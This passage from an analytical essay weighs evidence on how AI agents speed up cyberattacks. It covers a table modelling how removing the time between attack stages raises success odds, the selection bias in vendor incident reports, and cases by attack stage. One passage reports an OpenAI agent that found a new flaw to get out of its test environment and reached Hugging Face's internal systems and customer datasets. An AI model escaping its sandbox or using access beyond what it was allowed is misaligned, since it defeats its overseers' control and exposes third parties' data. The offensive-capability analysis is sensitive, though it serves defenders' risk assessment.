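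A table that lists AI's effect on each stage can miss most of this. Suppose an attack has five stages of two hours each, and the attacker spends ten hours between one stage and the next on reading results, planning and sleeping. The attack takes 50 hours. The race formula gives these chances of finishing before a defender who needs 24 hours on average:

| What AI does | Hours of work | Hours between stages | Chance of finishing first |
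|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 12% |
| Makes every stage five times as fast | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| Removes the time between stages | 10 | 0 | 66% |
| Does both | 2 | 0 | 92% |

An analyst who tests AI on each stage separately would predict a 17 per cent success rate for an agent that succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

The table therefore needs an extra row for the time between stages and an estimate of how many intrusions one person can supervise at once. Complete runs are better evidence of whether the agent will choose the right next step, because tests of single stages can't show that.

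### Who reports, and what goes unreported

Most of these cases come from companies with something to sell. Unit 42's account of the ten-hour attack ends by recommending one of its own services. The firm has also warned, CyberScoop reports, that AI has shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers. That may be right, but the firm sells its services to worried defenders. Anthropic's interests are mixed, since misuse of Claude is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the model is. Anthropic sees only what attackers do with its own models.

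Even whether an attacker used AI can be uncertain. Unit 42 found files and scripts that pointed to AI agents, but it also relied on the attacker's statements during the ransom negotiation, when an extortionist has good reason to seem formidable. The AI Incident Database describes the AI assistance in Sygnia's case as "purportedly" used.

Failed attacks are the largest gap in the records. Suppose attackers send AI agents against 1,000 companies. The agents get into 100 and reach the important servers at 20. All 20 of those companies call in investigators, but only eight of the other 80 notice the intrusion and do so. The investigators' files then contain 28 intrusions, of which 71 per cent reached the servers. In fact, the agents reached the servers in 20 per cent of all intrusions and 2 per cent of all attempts.

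Careless attackers are probably over-represented in recorded intrusions as well. Unit 42 could study the Chinese-speaking attacker because the AI agent had accidentally made the attacker's files public. Unit 42 also reports that basic security errors by attackers helped defenders disrupt a separate campaign against organisations in Latin America. Attackers who make fewer mistakes may use AI better, and investigators are less likely to find out how they use it.

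Finally, nobody observed the same attack without AI, but records of earlier attacks can at least replace a guess with a measurement. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases where the attackers revealed themselves, the median dwell time was five days. Unit 42's attacker was about 12 times as fast as that, rather than 34 times as fast, as the guess implied. The comparison is still rough because the victims and the amount of work differ.

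### Entry, movement and impact

The cases mostly support the estimate that AI adds little at entry when older routes still work. The attackers in the Sygnia and Unit 42 cases relied on existing weaknesses, and for the one attacker who worked both by hand and through an agent, the only confirmed successes came from the work done by hand. The main exception is OpenAI's agent, which found a new flaw when its test environment left it no ordinary way out. This fits the expectation that AI matters most where the usual routes are closed.

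For movement inside the network, the cases contradict the older estimates. The NCSC in 2024 and Murray and colleagues in 2025 both expected AI to help more at other stages, but agents have since done this work in the espionage campaign, the ten-hour attack and the Hugging Face intrusion. AI can help even when it makes mistakes. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an intruder whose AI-written script tried to reach cloud accounts that didn't exist, but who still gained administrative rights in under ten minutes. A table that still shows almost no uplift at this stage is wrong, though the cases can't supply a new success rate because they don't include failed attempts.

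The estimates for impact have changed least. A person directed the spies' final download, and a person negotiated with Unit 42's client. OpenAI's agent reached Hugging Face's internal systems, but the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to its test. No case shows that AI made a victim more likely to pay. The attacker in Unit 42's case may have been attempting this when they told an agent to write an 80-page audit of the victim's security and leave it behind.
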